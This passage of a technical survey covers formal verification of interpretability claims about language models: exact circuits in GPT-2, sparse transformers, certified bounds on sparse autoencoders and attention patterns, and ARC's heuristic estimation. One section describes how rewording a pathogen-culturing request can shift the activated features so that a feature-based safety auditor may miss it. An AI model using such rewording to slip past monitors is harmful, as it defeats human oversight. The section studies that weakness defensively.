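The right side is the robustness radius. With a margin of 0.5 and a norm of 40, it is 0.5/40 = 0.0125. For ε = 0.01, the margin can fall by at most 0.4, which leaves at least 0.1. For ε = 0.02, it can fall by 0.8, so some perturbation changes the answer. The calculation is interval arithmetic on a single affine step, and it is exact because it bounds the difference between the logits directly.

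Somani first tried this on a transformer with about 8,000 parameters and 128 possible inputs per task. The solver proved all four properties, for a quote circuit with three edges and a bracket circuit with six. This model's normalization step was made of linear pieces. When Somani retrained the same design, the robustness check returned "unknown" for half the inputs, because a small perturbation could cross from one piece to another. Somani found no perturbation that changed an answer, so the unknown results look like false alarms. A model without normalization passed every check.

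### Looking for an exact circuit in GPT-2

For the larger model, Somani replaced the parts of the GPT-2 architecture that are hard to verify before looking for a circuit. Sparsemax, a piecewise-linear substitute for softmax, produces the attention weights, and a variant of ReLU replaces GPT-2's smooth activation function. These changes raised the loss from 3.134 to 3.197.

Somani then removed all 25 normalization operations by replacing each with a fixed-scale affine map during 5,000 steps of further training. The replacement raised the loss by another 0.0087, to 3.206, and the maps could then be merged into the neighboring weights.

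The next step was an ordinary search for sparse circuits. Each attempt selected a circuit on one set of prompts and tested it once on new ones:

- On the first attempt, the quote circuit was right on all 256 new prompts, but the bracket circuit was right on only 247.
- On the second, with more prompts to learn from, the bracket circuit was right on 255 of 256.
- On the third, a quote circuit with 17 edges was right on 511 of 512. The bracket circuit was right on all 512, but it had 340 edges and included all 144 of the model's attention heads.

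Most of these would count as successes by average faithfulness, but an error on one prompt refutes a claim about every prompt. The search could remove the last bracket error only by keeping almost everything.

Both tasks amount to finding the opening character and copying its type, so the task itself does not explain why brackets were harder. Somani attributes the difference to how the trained model spreads each behavior over its heads. The result also depends on the search method and on setting the deleted parts to zero. Smallest circuits are hard to find, so the search may have missed a smaller exact circuit.

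Encoding attention heads for the solver was a second obstacle. Each head multiplies queries by keys, and with vectors of 768 numbers, the resulting nonlinear formulas were too large.

### Building the circuit instead

Somani replaced the attention step in two heads of the quote circuit with short programs. The programs determine where each head attends based on the tokens in the text and their positions. The heads still use learned weights to copy information, so for any given prompt their output is linear.

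A model may not use a program installed in it. When Somani retrained the whole model around the two programs, the model learned to choose correctly on every prompt, but deleting both programs then changed none of its choices. The earlier model could already manage largely without the two original heads, choosing correctly on 1,256 of 1,280 prompts after both were deleted.

In the final version, Somani froze all the other weights and trained only those inside the program heads. Without the programs these weights have no effect, so training cannot have created a new way around them. After this step, one of the two programs turned out to be unnecessary, and the finished circuit had three edges:

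embedding → first MLP → program head → logits

The solver confirmed all four properties on 1,280 prompts in about 67 seconds. Deleting any edge changed the circuit's choice on 640 prompts. The smallest robustness radius was 0.01515 and the median was 0.0226, so every prompt passed at ε = 0.01. The model's final loss was about 3.24, roughly 0.11 above that of the ordinary GPT-2 that Somani trained for comparison.

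The claim region contains only the listed prompts and small perturbations at the very end of the computation. Changing a word in a prompt may well move the residual vector by more than 0.015. Somani used the same 1,280 prompts to build the circuit and makes no claim about others, and the solver has found a counterexample outside the list. As Somani acknowledges, running the circuit on each prompt would be enough to compare its choices with the reference program's. Only the robustness proof goes beyond testing, because it covers infinitely many vectors.

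Edge necessity also holds only within the circuit. The complete model still contains the old detour, so it chooses correctly on 1,256 of the prompts even without the program heads. The proof therefore shows how the circuit closes a quotation when it runs alone, but not that the complete model depends on the circuit.

### Models that are sparse from the start

Another way to get a model with simple circuits is to train it to have few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

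They then looked for the smallest circuits that could perform 20 simple tasks, with the deleted parts set to their average activations. At the same level of performance, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model of similar ability. The circuit for closing a quotation has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP detects quote marks, and another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the quote-detecting neuron to find the opening quote, then copies the other neuron's value. Somani's circuit is broadly similar, with an early MLP followed by one head.

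For some circuits, a person can work out where the model will fail. One such circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough. If each opening bracket contributes 1, two brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but among 200 tokens only 0.01. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment caused the opposite error. A claim that this circuit counts brackets correctly would have to include a limit on the length of the text.

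Gao and colleagues tested their circuits by experiment and offered no proofs. They regard replacement with averages as an imperfect test of faithfulness. In a separate experiment, Somani applied a solver to circuits derived from theirs. A short program for closing quotations agreed with the circuit on every example in a dataset, but the solver found a three-token input on which they differ. For bracket counting, the solver proved that a program was correct over a limited set of abstract inputs. Both solver results concern a small network that imitates the circuit, not the circuit itself.

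Sparse models may also be readable at the level of individual weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of their nonzero weights can be explained individually, a far larger share than in dense models. Somani suggests combining sparse training with program heads, which might make exact circuits possible with fewer alterations.

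### Altering a model or explaining it as found

Building a model for verification has a precedent in software. Astrée works well partly because the engineers who write flight-control code accept a restricted form of C. If developers deploy the altered model, a proof about it applies to the system people use. In a model the size of GPT-2, Somani's changes reduced performance fairly little, but they made only one narrow behavior provable.

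Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability. They have not scaled beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

Hadad and colleagues' proofs are more relevant to anyone who needs to know about an existing model, because their method doesn't change the network it explains. Their method is limited by what verifiers can handle, and transformers are among the hardest cases. It also returns whatever circuit the network has, which may be most of the network. Somani's bracket circuit, which includes all 144 heads, suggests that this could be common in language models when a circuit has to be exact. A tolerance above zero allows smaller circuits, but only if the verifier's bounds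 are tight enough to prove them.

Gao and colleagues have tried to connect the two approaches. They train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other at every layer. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quote mark and translated the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. In a second test, on when a line of code should end in a colon, the effect was weaker. They train the bridges for a low average error, but carrying a proof over from the sparse model to the dense one would also require a bound on the largest gap between them.

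## Certified features and attention patterns in language models

In 2026, two groups at the Technical University of Munich tried to bound the inner workings of pretrained language models without altering them, whereas Hadad and colleagues proved facts about small image classifiers and Somani altered a language model before trying to prove anything about it. Ladner and Althoff bound how much sparse autoencoders and transcoders can differ from the layers they replace. Their bounds hold on the stated regions, but those regions may leave out real sentences. Zhang and colleagues try to prove that an attention head keeps attending to the same word when the input changes slightly. They start from the input itself, but most of their certificates depend on an error estimate that could be too low.

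### How much the features change

To interpret a model with a replacement network, a researcher reads off the most active features and their labels. A safety auditor might block a request that activates features about growing pathogens. This works only if the same features activate when someone rewords the request.

Ladner and Althoff tested this on sentences from Wikipedia. In each one they picked a target word with several meanings and reworded the text before it, either by replacing one word with a synonym, by replacing all the content words, or by having a language model rewrite the sentence. They compared the 20 strongest features at the target word before and after, using the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared features divided by the number of different features in the two lists together. If 14 of the 20 stay, the index is 14/26, or 0.54. The table gives averages over each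 model's layers:

| Model | Autoencoder, one synonym | Autoencoder, full rewrite | Transcoder, one synonym | Transcoder, full rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.20 | not tested | not tested |

GPT-2's autoencoder did worst. In its weakest layer, replacing one word with a synonym lowered the index to 0.27, and a full rewrite lowered it to 0.05, leaving about two of the original 20 features.

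These figures overstate the effect of ordinary rewording. Ladner and Althoff recorded the activations that the paraphrases produce, took the smallest box containing them, and ran an attack that searches the box for the point with the least overlap. If two paraphrases produce the activations (0, 0) and (1, 1), the box also contains (0, 1), which perhaps no sentence produces. Their main example is a request about how someone could "culture a sample" with laboratory equipment, and one permitted change replaces "someone" with "somebody". The attack found a point in the box at which all four biological features drop out of Gemma 2's top eight, but Ladner and Althoff do not show that any reworded sentence produces that point.

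A change in the features can also be correct, because the model may treat the two sentences differently. GPT-2's next-word prediction changed for 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases. An autoencoder that always output the same harmless features would get a perfect overlap score without explaining anything. Stability is therefore useful only alongside a bound on faithfulness.

### δ-equivalence

Let B be a region of activations at one layer. A replacement network is δ-equivalent to the model on B if, for every h in B,

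autoencoder: ‖h − SAE(h)‖∞ ≤ δ

transcoder: ‖MLP(h) − TC(h)‖∞ ≤ δ

The norm ‖·‖∞ is the largest absolute value of any coordinate. Ladner and Althoff call the network faithful if δ is "sufficiently small", but they set no threshold.

They bound the error with a difference network and a zonotope verifier called CORA. Size is the main obstacle, because GPT-2's autoencoder has 24,576 features for only 768 activations, and a zonotope could need a new error term for each feature. But a replacement network has only one nonlinear layer, with an affine step on either side. When B is a box, interval arithmetic gives the exact range of each feature's input. The verifier needs only this range to choose the lines that enclose the feature's activation function. It can then multiply the slopes and both affine steps into a single 768-by-768 matrix and collect the approximation errors in an interval. This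 cuts time and memory by a factor of about 32. A typical bound for one sentence at one layer took 1.4 minutes on a laptop.

Researchers usually can't compute the smallest valid δ, so they bound it from above and below. If an attack finds a point in B where the model and the replacement differ by 0.8, the smallest valid δ is at least 0.8. If the verifier proves that a δ of 2 is valid, the smallest is at most 2. To find a good upper bound, researchers normally start with a δ of 100, halve it after each proof and double it after each failure, then narrow the interval between the last success and the last failure.

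On GPT-2, the verifier could typically prove a δ below 1 for the autoencoder at layer 1. This bound offers limited reassurance because adversarial inputs changed the model's own activations by similar amounts. Faithfulness was lower at later layers. Imprecise verification cannot fully explain this, since the lower bounds from attacks rose along with the verified upper bounds. Transcoders generally had larger errors than autoencoders, as expected, because they have to imitate a computation rather than copy their input.

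The method also worked on an autoencoder for Llama 3.2 1B with 131,072 features, which keeps the 32 features with the largest inputs and sets the rest to zero. Over a region, the verifier may not know which 32 these are. From the range of each feature's input, it can work out that some are always among the 32, some never are, and the rest are undecided. If 20 are always on, exactly 12 of the undecided ones are on at any point, so the verifier has to allow for only the 12 largest contributions to each output. At layer 1, the median results were:

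| Rewording | Undecided features | Largest error found by attack | Verified bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One synonym | 5,336 | 0.055 | 0.225 |
| All content words | 100,559 | 0.097 | 0.727 |
| Full rewrite | 131,037 | 0.187 | 1.935 |

As the region grows, the verified bound rises from four to ten times the attack's result, because the verifier can rule out fewer features. The Gemma autoencoders cause a different problem, because their activation function jumps from zero to a positive value at a threshold and an enclosure has to cover the whole jump.

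### Retraining the autoencoder

Ladner and Althoff then retrained GPT-2's layer-6 autoencoder, leaving the language model unchanged. They used a form of certified training that penalizes the size of the error set the verifier computes. The verified bound fell by about 90%, and the number of features active on an unaltered sentence fell from 74 to 14.

Even so, the remaining bound on the autoencoder's error is large. Its median was about 50, and it was above 870 for a quarter of the test sentences. The boxes around the paraphrases had a median radius of 0.69 along their widest side, so the median bound is about 70 times larger than the variation the autoencoder is supposed to track.

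The features did not become much more stable either. To certify that a feature stays in the top 20, the verifier takes the lowest value the feature's input can have in the box and counts how many other features could reach that value. If fewer than 20 could, the feature is certified. Only two or three of the original 20 passed. Ladner and Althoff attribute this to the language model's own sensitivity to rewording, and the changed predictions support this explanation. But the test is also pessimistic, because the competing features may not all peak at the same point and the box contains points that no sentence produces.

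A further test used boxes with the same radius in every coordinate. The table gives the median verified bound:

| Radius | Original autoencoder | Retrained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.0 | 30.4 |
| 0.05 | 67.7 | 40.3 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 94.6 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 18,102 |

In the smallest box, retraining made the bound almost three times worse. A box that small contains little besides the original activations, so the retrained autoencoder probably reproduces those less accurately. Ladner and Althoff acknowledge a slight loss of accuracy of this kind.

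### From single layers to a whole model

All these bounds apply only within a region that Ladner and Althoff built for each layer from sampled activations, not by propagating a set of inputs through the earlier layers. The activations for a paraphrase they did not sample may therefore fall outside that region.

Their plan for closing this gap is to verify the model block by block, where a block is one attention layer and the MLP that follows it. Let Fₖ be the function that block k computes and Bₖ the box assumed at its input. The first box has to contain every permitted input. For each word, they take the convex hull of the embeddings of its synonyms, which covers all combinations of synonyms without listing them. The verifier then has to prove, for every block, that

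Fₖ(Bₖ) ⊆ Bₖ₊₁

If it succeeds, the activations for every permitted sentence stay inside the boxes throughout the model, and the faithfulness bound proved on each box applies to real inputs. Sound transfer functions chain in the same way.

The inclusion does not hold yet. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the sampled box is about five times too small. Ladner and Althoff suggest using more computation to get tighter bounds, enlarging the boxes, or retraining blocks of the language model. A tighter bound on one block would also make the next block easier to bound.

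Their measurements suggest that larger boxes would give much looser bounds. When the radius grew fivefold, from 0.1 to 0.5, the retrained autoencoder's bound grew about 190-fold. Retraining the language model would change what they set out to explain. The plan also requires boxes for every position in the text, because attention uses all the earlier words, whereas the current boxes cover only the target word.

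Even a complete proof would compare each replacement network with its layer only on the model's own activations, much like the component checks of Palumbo and colleagues. If researchers swapped in all the replacement networks at once, each would pass slightly wrong inputs to the next, so the researchers would also need a bound on how these errors grow.

### Constrained polynomial zonotopes

Zhang and colleagues take the embeddings of a sentence, let every number in them vary by up to ε, and ask whether a head's attention pattern can change. Multiplying queries by keys also multiplies their error terms together, and an ordinary zonotope has to replace these products with new, independent terms.

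Polynomial zonotopes keep the products. If x = e, where e is an error term between −1 and 1, then x·x is simply e², which lies in [0, 1]. Constrained zonotopes add equations that the error terms must satisfy. For example, two attention weights might be

s₁ = 0.6 + 0.1e₁ and s₂ = 0.4 + 0.1e₂

Their sum could be anything from 0.8 to 1.2. With the constraint e₁ + e₂ = 0, it is always 1.

Kochdumper and Althoff (2020) combined the two ideas in *Constrained Polynomial Zonotopes*. Their sets, which need not be convex, consist of a center plus multiples of products of error terms, where the error terms must satisfy polynomial equations. Gheorghe, Stoican and Alanwar (2026) explain in *Inclusion conditions for the Constrained Polynomial Zonotopic case* that removing the equations gives a polynomial zonotope, and making all the polynomials linear gives a constrained zonotope. Kochdumper and Althoff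 compared ten ways of representing sets on seven operations, including quadratic maps, intersections and unions, and only theirs had an explicit formula for every operation.

The sets can become large, because multiplying two sets with 100 terms each can give one with 10,000. Computing a bound from the result can also lose precision. For example, if q = 1 + e and k = 2 + e, with e between −1 and 1, then qk = 2 + 3e + e². Zhang and colleagues bound such a polynomial by taking the worst case of each term separately. This gives an exact upper bound of 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, but a lower bound of 2 − 3 + 0 = −1, although the true minimum is 0.

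Proving which word gets the most attention does not require softmax, because softmax never changes the order of the scores. The proof takes the difference between a rival word's score and the top word's score, expressed as a polynomial, and bounds it from above. If the bound is negative for every rival, the top word cannot change.

### Using the fact that attention weights sum to 1

Zhang and colleagues also certify how much attention a chosen group of words receives and how spread out the attention is. For these questions they need the weights themselves. Suppose a head's three weights lie in these ranges:

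s₁ in [0.5, 0.7], s₂ in [0.2, 0.5], s₃ in [0.1, 0.3]

Taken separately, the ranges allow s₁ and s₂ both to be 0.5, so they cannot show that s₁ is larger. But the weights sum to 1, and therefore

s₂ = 1 − s₁ − s₃ ≤ 1 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4

which is always less than s₁.

A simple procedure finds the worst case for any weighted sum of the weights. It sets every weight to its lower end, which uses up 0.8 in the example, then gives the remaining 0.2 to the weights that count most against the claim, without exceeding their upper ends. To make s₂ as large as possible compared with s₁, the procedure gives all 0.2 to s₂, which again yields 0.4.

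The constraint also tightens bounds on a head's output. If the three words have values 2, 1 and 1, the output is 2s₁ + s₂ + s₃. This equals 1 + s₁ because the weights sum to 1, so it lies between 1.5 and 1.7. Bounding each weight separately gives the wider range 1.3 to 2.2.

Zhang and colleagues list earlier transformer verifiers as unable to use this constraint. However, *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) mentions a "Softmax summation constraint" in an earlier verifier. This is apparently DeepT, which Bonaert and colleagues presented in *Fast and precise certification of transformers* (2021). DeepT could certify a classifier's output when any word in a long text might be replaced by a synonym. Zhang and colleagues' more novel contribution is to examine the attention pattern itself.

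### Two heads that detect repeated names

Kevin Wang and colleagues had identified heads 0.1 and 0.10 in GPT-2's first layer as duplicate-token heads, which attend from a repeated word to its earlier occurrence. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 60 sentences in which a name appears twice. With ε = 0.0005, they certified that head 0.10 keeps its top word in all 60 sentences, but could certify this for head 0.1 in only one. With ε = 0.001, the counts were 57 and 0, and with ε = 0.002 they could not certify either head on any sentence.

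Zhang and colleagues go too far in presenting this as a difference that inspecting single inputs cannot reveal. The heads already differ on unaltered sentences, where head 0.10 behaved as expected in all 60 and head 0.1 in only 36. A failed certificate does not prove that a pattern is unstable, but such false alarms probably do not explain most of the gap. Across all of GPT-2's first-layer heads, the method certified 70.2% of patterns with ε = 0.001, while the attack failed to change 72.7%, so few of the failures there can be false alarms.

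The perturbations are very small. In BERT-tiny, the smallest language model they tested, the two closest word embeddings differ by 0.030 in some coordinate, at least 15 times the ε of 0.001 to 0.002 they mostly use. The region around a sentence therefore contains no other sentence. In a separate test, they built a region more relevant to language, which contains five paraphrases of the same length and is up to 3,500 times wider than the usual one. The certificates for this wider region were weaker. They could certify the top word for 43% to 57% of the patterns of one BERT-tiny head and 0% to 57% of another's, depending on the set of paraphrases.

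A head with a stable attention pattern can still be unimportant. In a toy model with 1,218 parameters that has to find a marked word, the model could do without the head whose attention was more stable. That head's attention was stable because it depended little on where the marked word was. Across 20 retrained copies, accuracy under attack averaged 84.5% after removing the more stable head, compared with 78.5% for a standard method that removes the head with the smaller gradient.

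### An estimate inside the certificate

For heads beyond the first layer, the verifier also has to bound what the earlier layers do. When Zhang and colleagues propagated their sets through one layer after another, the sets became so loose that they could certify nothing in GPT-2's second layer. They therefore replaced all the earlier layers with a single linear approximation around the original input x₀:

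f(x₀) + εJ₁e₁ + εJ₂e₂ + … + r·e₀

Here f is the function that the earlier layers compute, and each vector Jⱼ describes how its output responds to one input coordinate. Eight words of GPT-2 text have 8 × 768 = 6,144 coordinates, of which they keep the 128 with the most influence. The vector r has to cover the coordinates they drop and the error of the linear approximation. The results for the word with the most attention were:

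| Model and layer | ε | Certified | Certified by CROWN | Unchanged by attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny, second layer | 0.002 | 92.5% | 51.2% | 95.0% |
| GPT-2, first layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 43.5% | 72.7% |
| GPT-2, second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 0.2% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2, third layer (one text) | 0.001 | 27.1% | 4.2% | 62.5% |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 0.8% | 90.9% |

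Every row except the first-layer one uses r. A sound r must account for the largest change in the gradient of f anywhere in the region. Zhang and colleagues cannot compute this, so they measure the change at 30 sampled points, take the largest value, add a correction and multiply by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2.

The largest value in a sample can only underestimate the largest value in the region. Suppose f(x) = 10·ReLU(x − 0.9) for x in [−1, 1]. The function is flat around x = 0, so the linear approximation there predicts 0 everywhere, while the true output at x = 1 is 1. The gradient is nonzero only in the last 5% of the region, and 30 uniformly random points have about a 21% chance of all missing that part. The estimated error is then 0, and doubling it still gives 0. Zhang and colleagues take half their points near the corners of the region, which would catch this case, but a region with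 6,144 dimensions has 2⁶¹⁴⁴ corners, too many to check.

The paper does give a sound formula for the error, based on how much each layer can magnify a change, but its certificates use a sampled estimate instead. In tests on a small model, the estimate was never more than 1.33% of the formula's bound, and the paper concludes that "soundness is therefore preserved by construction". This does not follow, because an estimate far below a proven upper limit could still be much too small. Using the formula would make the certificates sound, but in the worst case it gave an error of 249 where sampling gave 0.22. Normalization keeps that model's activations below about 2.6, before a learned rescaling, so a bound of 249 is almost certainly vacuous.

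With a safety factor of 1.5, Zhang and colleagues certified GPT-2's next word on two inputs where an attack then changed it. They raised the factor to 2 for GPT-2, which removed both false certificates and lowered the share certified at ε = 0.002 from 54% to 40%. They report no further counterexamples in 450 tests, but these cover only 150 texts, each at three values of ε, and include the texts they used to choose the factor. Even if 50 fresh GPT-2 texts produced no counterexamples, that would be compatible with failures on up to 6% of texts. Such a certificate is a useful, well-tested prediction, but it does not rule out a counterexample.

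### An error term that cancels too much

The formula has a second problem, which a larger safety factor would not fix. It multiplies the whole vector r by one error term, e₀, so the errors in all of a word's coordinates have to rise and fall together, even though the true errors need not.

If two logits can each be off by 1, the margin between them can be off by 2. But when both errors share e₀, they cancel in the subtraction, leaving no error in the calculated margin. Zhang and colleagues count this cancellation as an advantage of their design, but r limits only the size of each error, so the errors can differ. The cancellation would be an advantage if the two errors were equal, as when a model and its circuit receive the same input.

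One of their experiments fits the diagnosis that the method undercounts the coordinates it drops. In a sound method, keeping more coordinates exactly should tighten the bounds, or at least not loosen them. On BERT-tiny, the share of certified outputs instead fell from 96.7% with 32 coordinates to 90% with all 1,024, and the average margin fell too. The drop in certified outputs is only two texts out of 30.

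Some of the published figures also contradict the claim that no attack refuted a certificate. An attack should not be able to break a certified pattern, so the share of patterns certified should not exceed the share that survives the attack. In the fourth layer of a small test model, however, Zhang and colleagues certified 85% of 40 patterns, and only 80% survived.

The discrepancy is larger in the first layer of GPT-2, where the paper describes the method as fully analytical. For the amount of attention on chosen words, the method certified 95.4% of 480 cases with ε = 0.001, but 89.0% survived the attack. With ε = 0.005, it certified 85.4% and 44.8% survived, so the attack broke at least 195 certified cases. The paper notes that the attack succeeds where the certificate rules it out, but treats this as a strength of the method. The certified ranges for the spread of attention were also narrower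 on average than the ranges the attack reached. Either the certificate and the attack tested different things, or the analysis or the code contains an error.

The first-layer results about which word gets the most attention are better supported. In BERT-tiny, no normalization comes before the first attention step, so the scores are exactly quadratic in the perturbation and the bound on them has a short proof. GPT-2 normalizes first, so its bound needs an extra error term, but its certified shares never exceed the shares that survived the attack. A comparison across model sizes still seems to rely on a numerical optimizer to find the largest score difference, and such an optimizer can stop before finding it. No correction or published reply appears to have come out by early December 2026.

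Giving each coordinate of r its own error term would fix the cancellation but loosen the bounds. Replacing the sampled part requires a sound limit on how fast the gradient can change, which Zhang and colleagues suggest computing with interval arithmetic on second derivatives. Ladner and Althoff could also use a repaired version, because their layer-by-layer plan lacks a region at each layer that provably contains the activations of every permitted input, and the repaired version would produce these regions.

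## Worst-case bounds compared with average-case estimates

A sound bound has to allow for all the errors in an explanation combining in the most harmful way, which they seldom do. An explanation can therefore be accurate on almost every input and still give a vacuous bound. The main alternative to proof is to estimate what a network typically does and revise the estimate when new facts are found, an approach the Alignment Research Center is developing.

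### How errors add up

Suppose an explanation of a 48-layer model has an error of 0.1 at each layer in its estimate of the gap between two answers' logits, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. If all 48 errors have the same sign, they add up to 48 × 0.1 = 4.8. A sound bound must be at least 4.8 unless someone proves that the errors never all have the same sign.

If 48 errors of size 0.1 have independent signs, each equally likely to be positive or negative, their variances add. Each error has variance 0.1² = 0.01, so the total has variance 0.48 and standard deviation √0.48, or about 0.7. In general, n errors of size e total at most ne but typically about √n·e, so the worst case becomes less typical as networks get deeper.

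If the explanation gives the right answer a margin of 3, the worst-case bound on the model's margin is 3 − 4.8 = −1.8, which is too low to prove that the model also gives the right answer a positive margin. The model can disagree with the explanation only if at least 39 of the 48 errors reduce the margin. If the signs of the errors are independent, this happens about once in 130,000 inputs. The model and the explanation then agree on nearly every input, but nobody can prove that they agree on all of them, because there may be exceptions.

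The figure of 0.7 depends on the errors being independent. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the total is 0.48 × (1 + 47ρ). A correlation of 0.1 raises the typical total from 0.7 to about 1.7, and a correlation of 1 raises it to 4.8.

Layers can also magnify the errors they receive. If each layer magnifies an incoming error by a factor of up to K and adds 0.1 of its own, the worst case is

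0.1 × (1 + K + K² + … + K⁴⁷) = 0.1 × (K⁴⁸ − 1)/(K − 1)

| Largest magnification per layer, K | Worst-case total error |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 4.8 |
| 1.1 | 96 |
| 1.5 | 57 million |

K has to cover the error that the layer magnifies most. If a layer magnified errors in one direction by 1.5 and shrank all others, K would have to be at least 1.5, even though a typical error would hardly grow.

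Gross and colleagues, some of whose accuracy bounds became vacuous for this reason, call the problem "compounding structureless errors".

### The presumption of independence

In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) start from a rule that mathematicians already use informally. If we know nothing about how two quantities X and Y are related, we estimate the average of XY as the average of X times the average of Y. If someone later points out a relation, we revise the estimate. They call this kind of reasoning a heuristic argument.

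Suppose a program returns x·x, where x is equally likely to be anywhere in [−1, 1]. Each factor has an average of 0, so an estimate that ignores the relation between the factors gives 0 × 0 = 0. This is wrong because both factors are the same number, and the corrected estimate is the average of x², which is 1/3. Interval arithmetic also ignores the relation between the factors, but it returns [−1, 1], which is imprecise but still correct because it allows for every possible relation.

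Christiano and colleagues' main example is twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. Near 10,000, about one number in nine is prime. If the primality of x and of x + 2 were unrelated, both would be prime for about one x in 85, which predicts roughly one pair between 10,000 and 10,100. There are four. Some of the difference is chance, but the estimate also leaves out the fact that if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is odd too, which doubles the chance that x + 2 is prime. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%.

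Leaving out a relation can also make an estimate completely wrong. The same reasoning predicts just as many pairs of primes that differ by 1, and gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many. But one of any two neighboring numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. The probability of 1 accounted for chance but not for the possibility of a relation that nobody had noticed.

A proof cannot fail in this way, because it has to rule out every relation that could make the conclusion false. This requirement also makes proofs much harder to find. After sampling the 105 unsolved problems in number theory that Wikipedia listed, Christiano and colleagues guessed that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than three quarters of them.

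Extra information can make an estimate worse. If two relations have effects that cancel, accounting for only one of them makes the estimate less accurate. Someone who chooses which relations to mention could therefore push an estimate in either direction using only valid arguments.

Christiano and colleagues want a program, called a heuristic estimator, that takes a quantity and a set of arguments and returns a best guess of the quantity's value. They list six properties it should have. For example, its estimate for a sum should equal the sum of its estimates for the terms, and given a proof that a quantity is never negative, it should not return a negative estimate. They knew of no estimator with all six properties.

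The midpoint of a sound bound is not a reliable estimate. Suppose A and B are two bits that are too complicated to analyze. Exactly one of the four combinations (both 1, only A, only B, neither) occurs, so their probabilities must add up to 1. If we can prove only that each probability lies between 0 and 1, every midpoint is 1/2, and the four estimates add up to 2.

### Estimating a network's output from its weights

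In 2025, the Alignment Research Center adopted a more concrete goal, which it describes in *Competing with sampling*. It wants to estimate a network's average output from its weights at least as accurately as random sampling would with the same amount of computation. It conjectures that this is always possible, given a suitable explanation roughly no larger than the network. People need not be able to understand the explanation, and the center expects that they often won't.

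The estimate has to follow from the network's structure instead of generalizing from examples. Suppose a network takes 20 bits as input, and an initial argument gives an estimate of 0 for its average output. The network is then tested on 100 inputs and outputs 1 each time. A sampling method would estimate the average at 1. The center's kind of estimator would return only 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because it has not yet been given an argument that the other inputs behave the same way. It can return 1 only after receiving an explanation of why they do.

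Understanding the structure can save a lot of computation. In one of the center's examples, a detector reports a catastrophe only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling catastrophes directly would take around 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million. A sound bound that does not assume independence cannot go below 10⁻⁶, because the same rare inputs might meet all three conditions. The estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ is a trillion times lower, but its reliability depends on how good the reasons are for assuming independence.

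*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that does this for some networks with random weights. The networks' inputs follow a normal distribution, which has no largest value, so worst-case bounds give little information. For example, a network that computes the absolute value of x can return any number from 0 upwards, but its average output is about 0.8.

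Cumulant propagation carries a description of the activations through the network layer by layer, much like abstract interpretation. The description contains their means, covariances, and higher-order cumulants, which measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one. An affine step transforms these numbers exactly. For a ReLU, the method uses the first few terms of a series and drops the rest because they are usually small in a wide random network, where each neuron adds up many nearly unrelated contributions. A sound transfer function would have to account for the dropped terms.

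Wu, Lecomte and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough error, their estimation method needs about n times less computation than sampling on a network of width n. The theorem assumes polynomial activation functions. It covers only the error averaged over all random choices of weights, so it guarantees nothing about any particular network.

Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) compares mechanistic estimation with sampling on ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer. The best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the current code often takes longer to run than sampling.

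The method did especially well on rare events. Estimating an event's probability p from N samples gives a typical relative error of about 1/√(Np). When p is 1/N, the error is 100%, no better than always guessing zero. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples take, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues estimated probabilities of about one in 570,000, 100 times lower than 1/N, with a relative error below 30%.

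### Deeper networks and trained networks

The Alignment Research Center wanted help with deeper networks, where its methods break down, so it announced a contest in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026). Contestants received the weights of random networks and had to estimate each network's average output with limited computation. They could use any method, including sampling.

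Phase 1 used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons, and variants of sampling tended to do best. According to *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a survey of the published entries, the gain from tracking third-order cumulants fell from a factor of 46 at 4 layers to 1.3 at 32.

The survey also reports that in simpler versions of the method, errors from different layers were dependent and partly canceled each other, so correcting them partway through the network tended to make the final estimate worse. The estimates also shared a bias, and one contestant cut the mean squared error to about a third by multiplying them all by 0.992.

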